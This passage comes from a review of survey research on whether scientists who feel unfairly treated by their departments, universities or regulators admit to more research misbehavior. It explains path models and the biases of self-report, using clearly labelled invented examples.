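The prediction was on record before anyone filled in a questionnaire, so the researchers could not have formed it to fit the main result. This is less certain for the results on emotion and overwork, because the grant summary mentions neither. The grant's third aim was to find out how far scientists' social identity as scientists affects the link between injustice and behavior, a question carried over from the 2002 survey. The abstract of the 2010 paper does not mention identity and instead presents overcommitment to work as the personal characteristic that matters. However, Heuritsch credits the team's 2006 paper with already suggesting that overcommitment might be associated with misbehavior.

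### A sample that went beyond NIH grant holders

The team sampled from university departments instead of NIH databases. The grant summary lists health sciences, medicine, biology, chemistry and the social sciences. The sample therefore included sociologists who had never applied to the NIH. It also included biologists whose applications had failed, whom the 2002 mid-career sample left out.

The survey still missed some aggrieved scientists because everyone in it had a faculty post at a leading university, which many researchers want and never get. It included no scientists at companies or less prestigious universities and, unlike the 2002 survey, no postdoctoral trainees.

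Martinson, Crain, Anderson and colleagues (2009), in *Institutions' expectations for researchers' self-funding, federal grant holding, and private industry involvement*, used the same survey to show how much difference funding makes. They compared faculty with and without federal research money, and with and without ties to private industry.

| Self-reported behavior | Groups compared | With | Without |
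|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten serious misbehaviors | Industry ties | 28.5% | 21.5% |
| Misconduct | Industry ties | 12.2% | 7.1% |
| Always reported financial conflicts of interest | Industry ties | 96.0% | 98.6% |
| Reviewed papers or proposals carelessly or inappropriately | Federal funding | 9.6% | 3.9% |

Faculty with federal funding were also more likely to report at least one of the ten serious misbehaviors. This suggests that the 2002 rate, which came from an NIH-only sample, may be too high for scientists in general. The overall rate in the second survey must lie between 21.5% and 28.5%, the rates for the two groups when faculty are divided by whether they had industry ties. The 2002 rate was 33%, but the comparison is rough because the questions may have differed.

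The gap in careless reviewing between faculty with and without grants, 9.6% against 3.9%, could come largely from differences in opportunity rather than from grants making people less honest. Agencies often recruit reviewers from among the scientists they fund, and somebody who reviews thirty proposals a year has more chances to review one badly than somebody who reviews two. Opportunity is a less convincing explanation of the gap in misconduct between faculty with and without industry ties, because anyone who has data can falsify it.

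The same paper found that serious misbehavior and careless behavior were both more common among faculty whose universities expected them to bring in outside money. This pressure could produce a correlation between perceived injustice and misbehavior even if feeling unfairly treated had no effect on conduct. Professors who have to raise part of their own salaries may feel that their university treats them unfairly, and they may also cut corners to meet application deadlines. Separating the two explanations would require comparing people who face the same funding expectations but differ in how fairly they feel treated.

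### Misconduct, misbehavior and "ideal" behavior

The questionnaire covered behavior ranging from ideal conduct to questionable conduct to misconduct, whereas the 2002 survey had covered only things scientists should not do.

The second survey found surprisingly high rates of misconduct. In 2002, no more than 1.7% of respondents admitted to falsifying data or using someone's ideas without credit, the two items closest to the federal definition. In the second survey, 7.1% of faculty without industry ties reported misconduct, and the rate was higher among those with ties. Misconduct at leading universities is unlikely to have quadrupled in about four years. The category probably covered more than fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, or the questions described milder versions of them. The 2010 finding on "misconduct" therefore does not show that people who feel unfairly treated invent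 more data.

Scientists have less reason to lie about falling short of an ideal than about committing an offense, because admitting it carries little risk. Questions about ideal behavior also help test theories of why unfairness leads to rule-breaking. The survey found less ideal behavior among scientists who felt unfairly treated. This fits the group-value account, which predicts that they stop caring about their group's norms and so drop good practices as well as break rules. Aggrieved scientists who broke rules only to get ahead would have no particular reason to give up good practices that did them no harm. The finding also fits equity theory, since good practice usually takes effort. Anger alone, the mechanism in strain theory, explains it less well.

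Nearly everyone in the survey said they always reported financial conflicts, so this question is of little use for comparing groups. The figures were 96.0% for faculty with industry ties and 98.6% for those without. The difference is small in absolute terms, but failure to report was almost three times as common among faculty with industry ties (4.0% against 1.4%).

### Fairness in the department, the university and outside oversight

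A professor works in several organizations. Her department decides what she teaches and whether to recommend her for promotion. The university sets the rules on laboratory space and overheads. Outside organizations fund and regulate her work. She may think her department is fair and her university is not, and if a survey asked only one question about "your organization", she would have to average the two or choose between them.

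Under the grant, the researchers therefore planned to measure fairness at three levels: the department, the institution and the "task environment" of external bodies. They also chose this design because they eventually wanted to recommend remedies for whichever levels showed the strongest link between injustice and misbehavior. Training department heads, for example, could help if the trouble lay in departments but would achieve little if it lay with federal regulators.

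In the grant summary, the third level includes funding agencies, regulatory bodies and disciplinary organizations. In their 2010 paper, Martinson and colleagues describe it more narrowly, as fair treatment by "relevant regulatory bodies". The narrower version is more useful for predicting evasion because it separates grievances about oversight from grievances about rewards. Scientists with these grievances have different things to gain by breaking a rule. A scientist who resents an ethics board for holding up her study can get it done by hiding a procedure from the board, but this wouldn't help her get a grant that the NIH had rejected.

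The abstract of the 2010 paper states the main finding for justice "in one's workplace". It gives no separate result for regulators and does not rank the three levels. The finding is therefore reasonable evidence about scientists' relationship with their employers, but much weaker evidence about their relationship with those who oversee them.

Ethics boards do not clearly belong to one level either. At most US universities, the board is a university committee, staffed largely by faculty, that applies federal regulations. On the questionnaire, the psychologist whose drug study was refused may blame the university for appointing careless members, or the regulators for writing rules that made the members timid. Two scientists with the same grievance could therefore record it at different levels.

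A correlation between unfair oversight and misbehavior would also be harder to interpret than one between an unfair department and misbehavior, because boards and regulators react to violations. A scientist who skipped the consent forms may sincerely think it unjust that a board suspended his study, but his misbehavior came before his grievance. Scientists also differ in how much contact they have with oversight. A chemist who never studies people cannot evade an ethics board and has little occasion to feel wronged by one, while a psychologist can do both. Pooling chemists and psychologists would produce a correlation between feeling wronged and evading a board even if no psychologist ever evaded one for that reason.

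Research on business regulation gives some idea of what to expect. In *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) surveyed 341 chief executives of small Australian organizations to test whether the perceived fairness of the regulatory process explained changes in their organizations' compliance, and found mixed support. They examined six aspects of fairness similar to Leventhal's criteria, five of which grouped together statistically: consistency, correctability, control, impartiality and ethicality. Only control, roughly whether those affected have a say in the process, was significantly related to changes in compliance. In the psychologist's case, this would suggest that what mattered most was that nobody on the board asked her anything. The study is more relevant to oversight than a survey of workplace fairness is, but failing to comply with a regulation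 is not the same as covertly evading it, since an executive may simply lack the money to comply.

Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) combined the results of many studies of justice and job performance in ordinary workplaces. The relationships were no stronger when workers' behavior was directed at the source of the fair or unfair treatment, as when a worker stops helping a supervisor who slighted them. If the same holds for scientists, unfair treatment by their department could make them more likely to mislead an ethics board that has always treated them well, and the main 2010 finding would be more relevant to the evasion of ethics boards than it first appears. That is a large inference, however, from workers in general to researchers and from job performance to a specific covert act.

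### How the path model works

The 2010 paper also proposed an explanation of how unfair treatment might lead to misbehavior and who is most susceptible. The researchers examined this explanation with a path model, a set of linked equations usually drawn as boxes joined by arrows, where each box represents a variable. Each arrow's coefficient is the average change in the variable it points to when the variable it comes from increases by one unit and the other predictors stay the same.

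The first part of the explanation concerns affect, the psychologists' word for mood and emotion. Psychologists score positive affect (enthusiasm, interest) separately from negative affect (anger, anxiety), because a person can be low on both. The proposal is that unfair treatment changes how scientists feel, and that how they feel changes what they do. A variable that carries an effect in this way is a mediator. With U for perceived unfairness, N for negative affect and M for misbehavior, the equations are

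N = a × U + error

M = c × U + b × N + error

The effect that passes through emotion is a × b, and c is the effect through other routes. Suppose, using invented coefficients, that a = 0.40, b = 0.20 and c = 0.10. A scientist who perceives one unit more unfairness has 0.40 units more negative affect, which adds 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 to her misbehavior. Other routes add 0.10, for a total of 0.18, so about 44% of the effect passes through emotion. If b were zero, unfairness would still increase scientists' negative affect, but that increase would not affect their misbehavior.

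The second part concerns overcommitment, the inability to leave work alone. A moderator changes the strength of an effect without having to carry it. If overcommitment (O) is a moderator, the same insult from a department head upsets a professor who thinks about work all night more than it upsets one who goes home at five. The first equation gets two more terms:

N = a × U + d × O + e × (U × O) + error

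One more unit of unfairness now adds a + e × O to negative affect. If e = 0.20, and O is 1 for a scientist well above average on overcommitment and −1 for one well below, the effect of unfairness on negative affect is 0.60 for the first and 0.20 for the second. Multiplying these effects by b gives the resulting increase in misbehavior, which is 0.12 for the first scientist and 0.04 for the second. The emotional route is therefore three times as strong for the overcommitted scientist. Psychologists call this arrangement mediated moderation, and the 2010 paper lists the term among its keywords.

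### What the survey found about emotion and overcommitment

Overcommitted faculty reported more negative affect. Overcommitment also interacted with perceptions of unfair treatment in ways that were associated with more misbehavior. The theory also included positive affect, but the abstract gives no result for it, so the evidence for a role is stronger for negative affect.

Colquitt and colleagues' meta-analysis makes it plausible that injustice leads to misbehavior through emotion. Across workplaces, both positive and negative affect helped to explain the relationship between justice and performance, although which one mattered depended on the kind of justice and the kind of performance. Colquitt and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that fair treatment works by improving the relationship between employees and the organization, for example by making employees feel supported. It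 did not appear to explain counterproductive behavior, the category closest to misbehavior. This fits strain theory, in which anger leads to misbehavior, better than the group-value account, in which people stop following the rules as their attachment to the group weakens.

The overcommitment scale seems to measure something other than long hours, so the result on overcommitment may not just reflect busy people making more mistakes. In Heuritsch's survey of astronomers, the six overcommitment statements from Siegrist's questionnaire formed a statistical cluster separate from the statements about effort. Answers to the six were also acceptably consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An astronomer can thus have a heavy workload and still be able to stop thinking about it.

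Overcommitted scientists might react more strongly to unfairness for several reasons. They have put more into their work, so under equity theory the same reward would seem less fair to them. Their self-respect may also depend more on their work, which would make disrespect hurt more. This resembles the group-value prediction about people who cared about their group and then felt contempt, except that the scale measures attachment to work, not to the university. Or they may simply run more projects, and so have more opportunities to break rules when they are angry.

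Whether an interaction appears can also depend on whether researchers measure misbehavior in percentage points or in odds. Suppose that 10% of relaxed scientists and 30% of overcommitted ones misbehave when treated fairly, and that unfair treatment doubles everyone's odds of misbehaving. Those shares would rise to 18% and 46%. The effect of unfairness is the same for both groups in odds, but twice as large for the overcommitted in percentage points (16 against 8). On either measure, the overcommitted scientists who feel unfairly treated misbehave the most. That would be enough for a university that wanted to know whom to worry about, but it would not show that overwork makes people more sensitive to injustice.

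The researchers chose the direction of causation in their model, and others have chosen differently. In Heuritsch's model, overcommitment can result from perceived injustice, as well as or instead of changing its effect. A bad mood can also make a fair department look unfair. The faculty answered all the questions at one time, so the survey could not establish which came first.

### What the second survey added to the first

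| | 2002 survey | 2006–2007 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People sampled | Mid-career scientists and postdoctoral trainees with recent NIH support | Faculty in biomedical and social science departments, with or without federal funding |
| Questionnaires mailed | 7,760 | 5,000 |
| Fairness of what | Effort and reward in one's own job; decisions in science generally | Treatment by department, university and regulatory bodies |
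| Conduct | Misbehavior | Misbehavior, misconduct and "ideal" behavior |
| Who might react most strongly | Those whose identity as scientists is vulnerable | Those overcommitted to their work |

The second survey replicated the first survey's central finding that scientists who feel unfairly treated admit to more misbehavior. Its questions were about respondents' own institutions, and the respondents did not necessarily have NIH funding, so the 2002 link was not peculiar to NIH grant holders. Both surveys could still share a flaw, because the same four researchers wrote both papers on injustice and relied on mailed self-reports each time.

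The second survey was less suited to retesting the claim that injustice matters most to scientists with vulnerable careers. Assistant professors without tenure have reason to feel insecure, but they already hold a post that most postdocs are still competing for. The overcommitment result points to a different susceptible group, which may include many secure and successful people. An overcommitted full professor has little to fear from complaining to the dean. If such a professor still responds to unfairness by breaking rules, a lack of safe ways to object cannot be the whole explanation.

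## Later surveys of research climate and fairness

To replicate the finding of the first two surveys, a study has to measure both how fairly scientists think they are treated and their own misbehavior. Most later surveys measured only one of these. Some covered research climate, which is broader than fairness, and some covered misbehavior that respondents had seen in others. The results mostly agree with the original ones, but they are weaker evidence of a link between perceived unfairness and misbehavior than the number of surveys suggests.

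### The Survey of Organizational Research Climate

In the second half of 2009, two members of the original team, Martinson and Crain, tried out a new questionnaire, the Survey of Organizational Research Climate. They and a colleague invited 2,837 randomly selected faculty members and postdoctoral fellows in biomedicine and social science to complete it, at 40 academic health centers in top-tier US research universities. *Perceptions of research integrity climate differ between academic ranks and disciplinary fields* defines an organization's climate as the meaning its members share about the events, policies and procedures they experience.

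The questionnaire has 28 scored questions in seven subscales. *Perceptions of Research Integrity Climate in Hungarian Universities*, which used a translated version, describes an answer scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"), with a separate option for "no basis for judging".

| Subscale | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Resources | Whether the institution's guidance on responsible research works and people know how to report misconduct |
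| Regulatory quality | How fairly and respectfully ethics committees and similar bodies treat researchers, and how well they know the research they review |
| Departmental norms | How much colleagues value honesty and other norms of scholarship |
| Integrity socialization | How well the department teaches newcomers to do research responsibly |
| Supervisor relations | How fairly supervisors treat the people they supervise |
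| Integrity inhibitors | Pressure to win funding, suspicion among colleagues and other obstacles to integrity |
| Departmental expectations | What the department demands of its researchers |

A scientist can think well of her university's research climate and still feel unfairly treated. The psychologist whose drug study was refused might give her university top marks for its guidance and its honest colleagues, and the lowest mark for its ethics board. Her grievance would show up in the regulatory quality subscale, which combines procedural justice (whether the committee understands the research) with interactional justice (whether it is respectful). This subscale comes closer to measuring the fairness of a review than anything in the 2002 survey.

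The 2009 questionnaire also contained five measures of organizational justice, which let the team check how research climate relates to perceived justice. The coefficients linking the climate subscales to the justice measures ranged from 0.13 to 0.95, so some parts of the climate followed perceived justice closely and others hardly did. Designers of a new questionnaire want this variation, because a climate survey that only reproduced the justice scores would be redundant. The variation also means that a link between climate and misbehavior is not necessarily a link between injustice and misbehavior.

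Crain, Martinson and Thrush published the follow-up on conduct in 2013. *Initial Results from the Survey of Organizational Research Climates (SOuRCe)*, a later paper on the questionnaire's use in the US veterans' healthcare system, summarizes it. About 1,000 people reported on their own behavior, from ideal practice to misconduct. The researchers grouped four careless practices as "neglect", and more than 46% of respondents admitted to doing at least one of them in the previous three years. Better scores on five of the seven subscales were associated with less neglect, as expected. These associations were similar in strength, and all had p-values below 0.001.

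This is the best later evidence on scientists' own conduct from a survey that covered fairness in any detail. Neglect is also the kind of misbehavior that the group-value account predicts. However, it is very different from misleading an ethics board, and a count of five out of seven does not show whether regulatory quality was one of the five. The 2009 survey had collected perceived justice and self-reported conduct from the same people, which is what a third direct test would need, but the follow-up was about climate.

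### Amsterdam: misbehavior seen in others

Haven, Tijdink and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining variance in perceived research misbehavior*, used the climate questionnaire in the Netherlands. Between May and July 2017 they invited every researcher they could reach at two universities and two academic medical centers in Amsterdam, about 7,500 people including PhD candidates. Of these, 1,298 (17%) gave usable answers. Martinson co-wrote the paper with four others, so the survey is not fully independent of the original team.

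Each respondent reported whether they had observed 20 misbehaviors drawn at random from a list of 60. The seven climate subscales together explained 22% of the variance in observed misbehavior. Attitudes to publishing and publication stress explained 16%, and gender, academic rank and field explained 7%. All three groups together explained 34%, less than their sum of 45%, mainly because people who thought well of the research climate also thought better of the publication system. The publication factors raised the explained share by less than 3 percentage points when the researchers added them last. Climate would also have added less than 22% if they had added it last.

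The 22% needs some care. The researchers calculated it as

explained share = 1 − V₁ / V₀

where V₀ is how much respondents differ from one another in their overall tendency to report misbehavior, and V₁ is how much they still differ once the model includes the climate. Differences between respondents made up only about 17% of the variation in the answers. The rest came from differences between one misbehavior and another, and from chance. Climate therefore accounts for roughly 0.22 × 0.17, or 4%, of the variation in all the answers. The higher figure is the right one for comparing researchers with each other. For guessing whether a particular researcher has seen a particular misbehavior, the lower one is closer.

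Of the subscales taken one at a time, integrity inhibitors explained the most, at 17%, followed by departmental norms at 15% and supervisor relations at 11%. Regulatory quality explained the least, at 5%, and less than 1% when the researchers weighted each misbehavior by its perceived harm to the validity of research.

The low share is weaker evidence against a link between unfair review and misbehavior than it appears, because it partly reflects how little the ratings varied. Respondents probably differed less in how they rated regulators than in how they rated their departments, and a rating that hardly varies cannot explain much. For each extra point that respondents gave their regulators, the odds that they had seen a given misbehavior were about 37% lower, the third-steepest slope of the seven subscales (the figure for supervisors was 35%). Each subscale was analyzed separately, though,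 without adjustment for the others, and somebody who thinks the ethics committee is unfair may also have a bad department.

### Astronomers: a direct measure of justice

Heuritsch asked about justice directly, as the original team had. The astronomy survey reached an estimated 13,000 to 15,000 astronomers worldwide, and 3,509 answered at least part of it. They rated effort and reward, as in the 2002 survey, and the fairness of resource allocation, peer review, grant applications and applications for telescope time. They also reported how often they observed 18 kinds of misbehavior in astronomy.

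On average, the astronomers rated all four processes as more fair than unfair and reported only slightly more effort than reward, with an effort-reward ratio of 1.15.

Heuritsch expected both distributive and procedural injustice to go with more observed misbehavior. Of the six measures of fairness, only the fairness of telescope-time applications had a statistically significant effect; effort, reward and the fairness of the other three processes did not. Astronomers who rated telescope-time applications one point less fair reported misbehavior as 0.106 points more frequent, and the measure explained 2% of the variance. The paper's conclusion lists telescope time among the null results, which contradicts its results section. The one significant result could easily be due to chance. If none of the six measures mattered and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one would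 pass the usual 5% test would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

Perceived publication pressure had a much larger effect, with a coefficient of 0.373. It explained 19% of the variance according to the journal version, corrected in 2023, and 10% according to Heuritsch's preprint. Whichever figure is right, the comparison is biased toward publication pressure, because one group of statements in the pressure questionnaire concerns the suspected consequences of pressure for science. A person who believes that pressure corrupts astronomy would score high on pressure and would presumably report more misbehavior too. The list of misbehaviors has a similar problem. The most frequently observed item was proposing a research question solely because the topic is "hot". This is a natural response to publication pressure, and many scientists would not call it misbehavior.

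The null results on fairness do not prove that fairness is irrelevant. The statistical model used only 520 of the 3,509 respondents, because it dropped anyone with a missing answer and because astronomers who had not applied for a grant or telescope time in the past five years never saw the questions about those processes. The model's fit was 0.80 on one common index, and the paper elsewhere treats values above 0.9 as good.

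Heuritsch also assumes that publication pressure makes people see injustice, and estimates the effect of fairness with pressure held constant. But the causation could run the other way. An astronomer who loses telescope time to a favored rival might then feel she must publish more to keep her job, and the model would attribute most or all of the resulting misbehavior to pressure rather than to the unfair decision. Under Heuritsch's assumptions, the indirect effect of pressure on observed misbehavior through telescope-time fairness is 0.032, about a twelfth of the direct effect.

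In Heuritsch's survey, PhD students and postdocs rated resource allocation and peer review as fairer than full professors did, and PhD students also rated grant applications as fairer. Heuritsch had expected early-career astronomers to see more injustice, and suggests that senior people have simply had more occasions to meet unfairness. In the 2002 survey, the link between perceived injustice and misbehavior seemed strongest among scientists with insecure careers. Heuritsch's result doesn't contradict this, but it does count against assuming that these scientists also perceive the most injustice.

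Heuritsch (2023), in *Reflecting on motivations*, used the same data to study why astronomers publish. The paper found that pressure is associated with observed misbehavior, but this does not independently confirm the earlier finding because the respondents are the same.

### Why observed misbehavior is a different outcome

Neither the Amsterdam survey nor the astronomy survey can replicate the original finding, because the person who feels unfairly treated need not be the person who misbehaves. Two invented departments illustrate this. Department A has 20 researchers. The department head's favorite gets the best students and the most laboratory space, and falsifies data. The other 19 know about it and feel unfairly treated by the department. Department B also has 20 researchers, all of them content and honest.

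| | Feel unfairly treated (19 people) | Feel fairly treated (21 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Have seen a colleague misbehave | 19 | 0 |
| Have misbehaved themselves | 0 | 1 |

Among these 40 people, perceived injustice would correlate perfectly with reports of observed misbehavior, but a survey of their own conduct would show that the only offender feels fairly treated.

In this example, seeing the misbehavior may help make the department feel unfair. Parts of the climate questionnaire build in this link, because a researcher who has watched colleagues fabricate data can hardly report that those colleagues value honesty. Low scores on departmental norms and high scores on observed misbehavior therefore partly measure the same thing. In Amsterdam, the strongest results were for the subscales on norms and on inhibitors, which include suspicion among colleagues. The two subscales closest to fair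 treatment, supervisor relations and regulatory quality, overlap less with observed misbehavior, and their results were weaker.

Whether researchers have seen misbehavior also depends on their academic rank. In Amsterdam, the odds of having seen a given misbehavior were about 85% higher for associate and full professors than for PhD students. Professors have been around longer and have read more drafts, so the difference doesn't show that they behave worse.

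Both teams had reasons for asking about other people's misbehavior. Heuritsch pointed out that scientists tend to underreport their own, and hoped that this would offset any overreporting of other people's. Haven and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured others' conduct, but thought it reasonable to expect a similar pattern for respondents' own. Crain's team had found some support for this. In their data, inhibitors were strongly related to respondents' own misbehavior and better norms went with less of it, and these same two subscales had the strongest associations in Amsterdam. Observed misbehavior may therefore be a fair stand-in for identifying which departments have a problem, but it is a poor one for testing whether the aggrieved people in a department are the ones who break the rules.

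*Leaving academia*, a study of why people abandon PhDs, has the same limitation. It reports weak to moderate correlations between a poor climate and nearly all the questionable practices that respondents perceived in their work environment.

### The International Research Integrity Survey

The largest of the later surveys did ask about respondents' own conduct. Brooker and Allum (2024), in *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, analyzed answers from 39,699 researchers, 87% of them in Europe and under 5% in the United States. The 2021 survey was part of a project funded by the European Commission and sampled researchers who had published articles. Respondents reported how often in the past three years they had done each of eight things in their work, such as withholding findings that weakened their theories or supervising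 junior colleagues inadequately. One item, "carrying out research without getting the required ethical approval", comes close to evading an ethics board. Brooker and Allum averaged the eight items into a single score, so their models do not show what predicts working without ethical approval.

They had no scale of organizational justice. Two of the descriptions that respondents compared with their own workplace come near it:

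- Researchers can consult a qualified person in confidence about integrity concerns, and the institution detects and sanctions breaches "in a fair and standardized way".
- The working environment is collegial, without harmful publication pressure, detrimental power imbalances or conflict.

Only the first question mentions fairness, and it concerns how an institution deals with people accused of breaking rules, which most respondents will never have experienced. It also covers two things at once, so a researcher whose university has a helpful adviser but an arbitrary disciplinary committee has no good way to answer.

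Both descriptions were associated with slightly fewer questionable practices. Researchers whose workplace was one standard deviation closer to the first description scored 0.08 standard deviations lower on questionable practices, or 0.05 once the model included the working environment. The figure for the working environment was 0.10, which corresponds to about 1% of the variance. Integrity training made no clear difference in the fuller models. Commitment to scientific norms, such as sharing findings openly and considering all new evidence, was a better predictor than any of these, at 0.15.

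With almost 40,000 respondents, Brooker and Allum could also compare groups in a way that earlier researchers could not. A good working environment mattered most to early-career researchers:

| Career stage (permanent contract) | Change in questionable practices per standard deviation of better environment |
|---|---|
| Early | −0.12 |
| Middle | −0.07 |
| Late | −0.06 |

The association was stronger by another 0.03 for researchers on temporary contracts. An early-career researcher on a temporary contract would thus have a figure of about −0.15, two and a half times that of a late-career colleague with a permanent post. Martinson's team reported the same pattern in 2006 for scientists whose professional identity is vulnerable. The newer evidence comes from different researchers, mostly on a different continent, with a sample large enough to measure the pattern. It supports the 2006 finding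 indirectly, since power imbalances and conflict overlap with injustice but publication pressure is a different problem. Researchers with no contract at all, arguably the least secure, did not differ reliably from those with permanent posts.

Early-career researchers in Brooker and Allum's survey also reported more questionable practices than anyone else, whereas in the 2002 survey mid-career scientists admitted to more than early-career ones. The scoring may explain part of this difference. In 2002, a postdoc who had never dealt with a funder was scored as not having given in to one. Brooker and Allum let people answer "does not apply" and left those items out of the average, so a lack of opportunity no longer lowered a person's score. The two surveys also used different lists of practices and took place in different countries and decades.

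Brooker and Allum also found that less than 1% of the variation in questionable practices lay between organizations, and less than 2% between countries. If universities differed greatly in how fairly they treated people, and that drove misbehavior, the share between organizations should be larger. But the study had only about five respondents per organization, and it identified organizations by the domain of respondents' email addresses, which groups fair and unfair departments at the same university together. Colleagues in the same department can also disagree completely about how fairly their university treats them. The result counts against the idea that misbehavior is concentrated at certain universities, but it doesn't show whether people who feel wronged misbehave more than others at the same university.

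Researchers in industry reported more questionable practices than those in academia, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Like the other figures, this one does not include a measure of how fairly their employers treated them.

### Newer work

Brooker's (2026) doctoral thesis, *An empirical investigation into the social, psychological, and structural correlates of researcher misbehaviour*, includes the 2024 paper as the first of three studies. Only that study uses the international survey, so the thesis adds no further result from it. The second study uses data from another international project to test whether researchers who think their peers cut corners do so themselves, which the Amsterdam and astronomy surveys did not test. For the third, Brooker collected new data on values, motivations, personality, political orientation, and pressure to publish and win funding. The thesis summary does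 not list perceived fairness among the factors in the second or third study.

*Deviant Behavior in a Moderated-Mediation Framework of Incentives, Organizational Justice Perception* (2019), a survey of 311 academics, is a closer match on fairness. Academics' enthusiasm for incentives such as performance-related pay was related to how likely they were to engage in deviant behavior, and the strength of that relationship depended on how fair they thought their organization was. In workplace research, however, employee deviance includes loafing and ignoring instructions as well as dishonesty, so an academic can be deviant in this sense without mishandling data.

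Martinson, Smallfield and colleagues (2025) describe the development and validation of a new questionnaire in *Climate of Accountability, Respect, and Ethics Survey (CARES)*. Respect is part of interactional justice, which the 2006 paper did not treat separately. A survey that combined the new questionnaire with self-reports of conduct could help fill that gap.

### The later surveys compared

| Survey | Sample | Fairness measure | Whose conduct | Result |
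|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research climate survey, 2009, and follow-up | About 1,000 US faculty and postdocs | Climate subscales, including fair treatment by regulators; separate justice measures | Own | Five of seven climate subscales associated with less neglect |
| Haven and colleagues | 1,298 researchers in Amsterdam | Climate subscales | Others' | Climate explained 22% of variance; fair treatment by regulators, taken alone, 5% |
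| Heuritsch | 3,509 astronomers, 520 in the model | Effort and reward; fairness of four processes | Others' | Telescope-time fairness explained 2%; no significant effect of effort, reward, resource allocation, peer review or grant applications |
| Brooker and Allum | 39,699 researchers, mostly in Europe | No justice scale; one item partly about fair handling of breaches | Own | Small associations with handling of breaches (−0.05 to −0.08) and working environment (−0.10); no clear effect of integrity training |
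| *Deviant Behavior in a Moderated-Mediation Framework of Incentives, Organizational Justice Perception* | 311 academics | Perceived organizational justice | Own, but workplace deviance in general | Justice altered the link between incentives and deviance |

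## What anonymous self-report surveys can establish

In both surveys by Martinson's team, scientists who felt unfairly treated admitted to more misbehavior. This association does not establish that unfairness causes misbehavior. Offenders may excuse themselves by blaming the system, competition or personality may affect both answers, aggrieved people may be more candid, or the people who reply may be unusual.

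The best data for weighing these explanations come from a Dutch national survey. In *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) asked 6,813 researchers about organizational justice and their own conduct. Each standard deviation increase in perceived fairness was associated with 9% lower odds of frequently engaging in at least one of 11 questionable practices (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 0.98). The link therefore also appears in another country and with different researchers, but it is small. If 50% of people at one level of perceived fairness frequently engaged in these practices, about 52% would at a level one standard deviation lower.

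### Grievance as an excuse

A scientist who has dropped an awkward result but still wants to think of herself as honest may come to believe that grant panels are rigged, because that belief gives her an excuse. In that case, her misbehavior caused her grievance. Scientists do accept excuses for other people's conduct. In *Grounds for Ambiguity*, 107 NIH-funded principal investigators found questionable practices more defensible when there was a justifiable motive for them.

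The timing of the questions makes this explanation hard to dismiss. The 2002 questionnaire and the Dutch one both asked about conduct over the previous three years, but about perceived fairness at the time of the survey. Much of the conduct therefore came before the measured perception that supposedly caused it. Many grievances last for years, so respondents may still have felt wronged before they misbehaved, but the surveys did not record when those feelings began. *Riding the fifth wave* reviews other research that treats perceived fairness as an effect.

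Martinson's team predicted the correlation before their second survey, but self-justification would produce the same correlation. Better evidence against it is that the team also found less "ideal" behavior among faculty who felt unfairly treated. People who merely fall short of an ideal have little to excuse, so self-justification is unlikely to be the whole explanation. To determine how much it contributes, researchers would need to know how fairly each person felt treated before misbehaving.

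### Competition, personality and mood

A field with one permanent job for every twenty postdocs will produce many disappointed people and many temptations to cut corners. To account for such competition, Gopalakrishna and colleagues compared researchers with similar scores for competitiveness and for work, publication and funding pressure. The odds ratio after this adjustment was 0.91, so competition as they measured it does not fully explain the link.

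The adjustment for competition could be too weak or too strong. The competitiveness scale had a reliability of only 0.70, so some of the effect of competition probably remains in the result. But an unfair promotion decision may make a researcher feel pressure to publish, and holding pressure constant would then remove part of the effect of unfairness.

*Personality Traits Are Associated with Research Misbehavior in Dutch Scientists* (Tijdink, Bouter and colleagues, 2016) measured personality in 535 biomedical scientists, which the other Dutch survey did not. Scientists who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others and disregard conventional morality, admitted to worse misbehavior. Each standard deviation increase in Machiavellianism was associated with a severity score about 12% higher. People who manipulate others may also assume that grant panels are crooked, but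 this is conjecture because the 2016 survey included no questions about fairness.

The Dutch result corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.05, which a weak common cause could produce by itself. A trait that correlated at 0.22 with both perceived unfairness and misbehavior would be enough, since 0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05.

Repeated surveys of the same people could largely rule out personality as the explanation for the link between perceived injustice and self-reported misbehavior. Personality changes little from year to year, so it could not explain why a biologist keeps worse records in the years when she feels cheated. Mood is harder to rule out because it changes. Someone who answers the questionnaire on the day of a rejection may judge both the university and their own conduct harshly. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking about fairness and conduct on different days, or by checking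 conduct against records.

### When aggrieved people admit more

Suppose that 30% of aggrieved scientists and 30% of contented ones have misbehaved, but the aggrieved offenders are more willing to admit it.

| | Aggrieved | Contented |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misbehaved | 300 | 300 |
| Share of offenders who admit it | 90% | 70% |
| Admissions | 270 | 210 |

The survey would show misbehavior rates of 27% in the first group and 21% in the second. The odds of admitting misbehavior would be 270/730 = 0.37 and 210/790 = 0.27, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.4 even though the groups do not differ in actual misbehavior. A larger sample would only make this false result look more certain.

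A much smaller difference in willingness to admit misbehavior could account for the Dutch result. For example, two groups of researchers might perceive different levels of fairness but have the same share, 60%, who frequently engage in questionable practices. If 87% of those offenders admitted it in the group that felt less fairly treated, and 83% did in the other group, the survey would record rates of about 52% and 50%.

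Nobody knows whether scientists who feel unfairly treated admit misbehavior more readily than others. Those who are angry with their university have less reason to protect its reputation, and may see an admission as evidence against the system. But scientists who distrust their institution may also distrust a promise of anonymity, and admit less. In that case, the surveys would understate the link between perceived injustice and misbehavior.

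Martinson's team regarded their figures as conservative because some offenders would keep quiet. That is a good argument about prevalence, the share of scientists who misbehave. The link with injustice depends on something else. If innocent people never say yes, then

share who admit = share who misbehaved × share of offenders who admit

Suppose that 40% of aggrieved scientists and 20% of contented ones misbehaved, and that half the offenders in each group admit it. The survey would then show rates of 20% and 10%, so the aggrieved group's rate would still be twice the other's. The odds ratio would fall from 2.7 to 2.25. Equal underreporting therefore makes the link look somewhat weaker but cannot create one. A false link can appear if offenders in one group are more willing to admit misbehavior, or if ambiguous wording leads more innocent people in one group to say yes.

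### How question format changes admission rates

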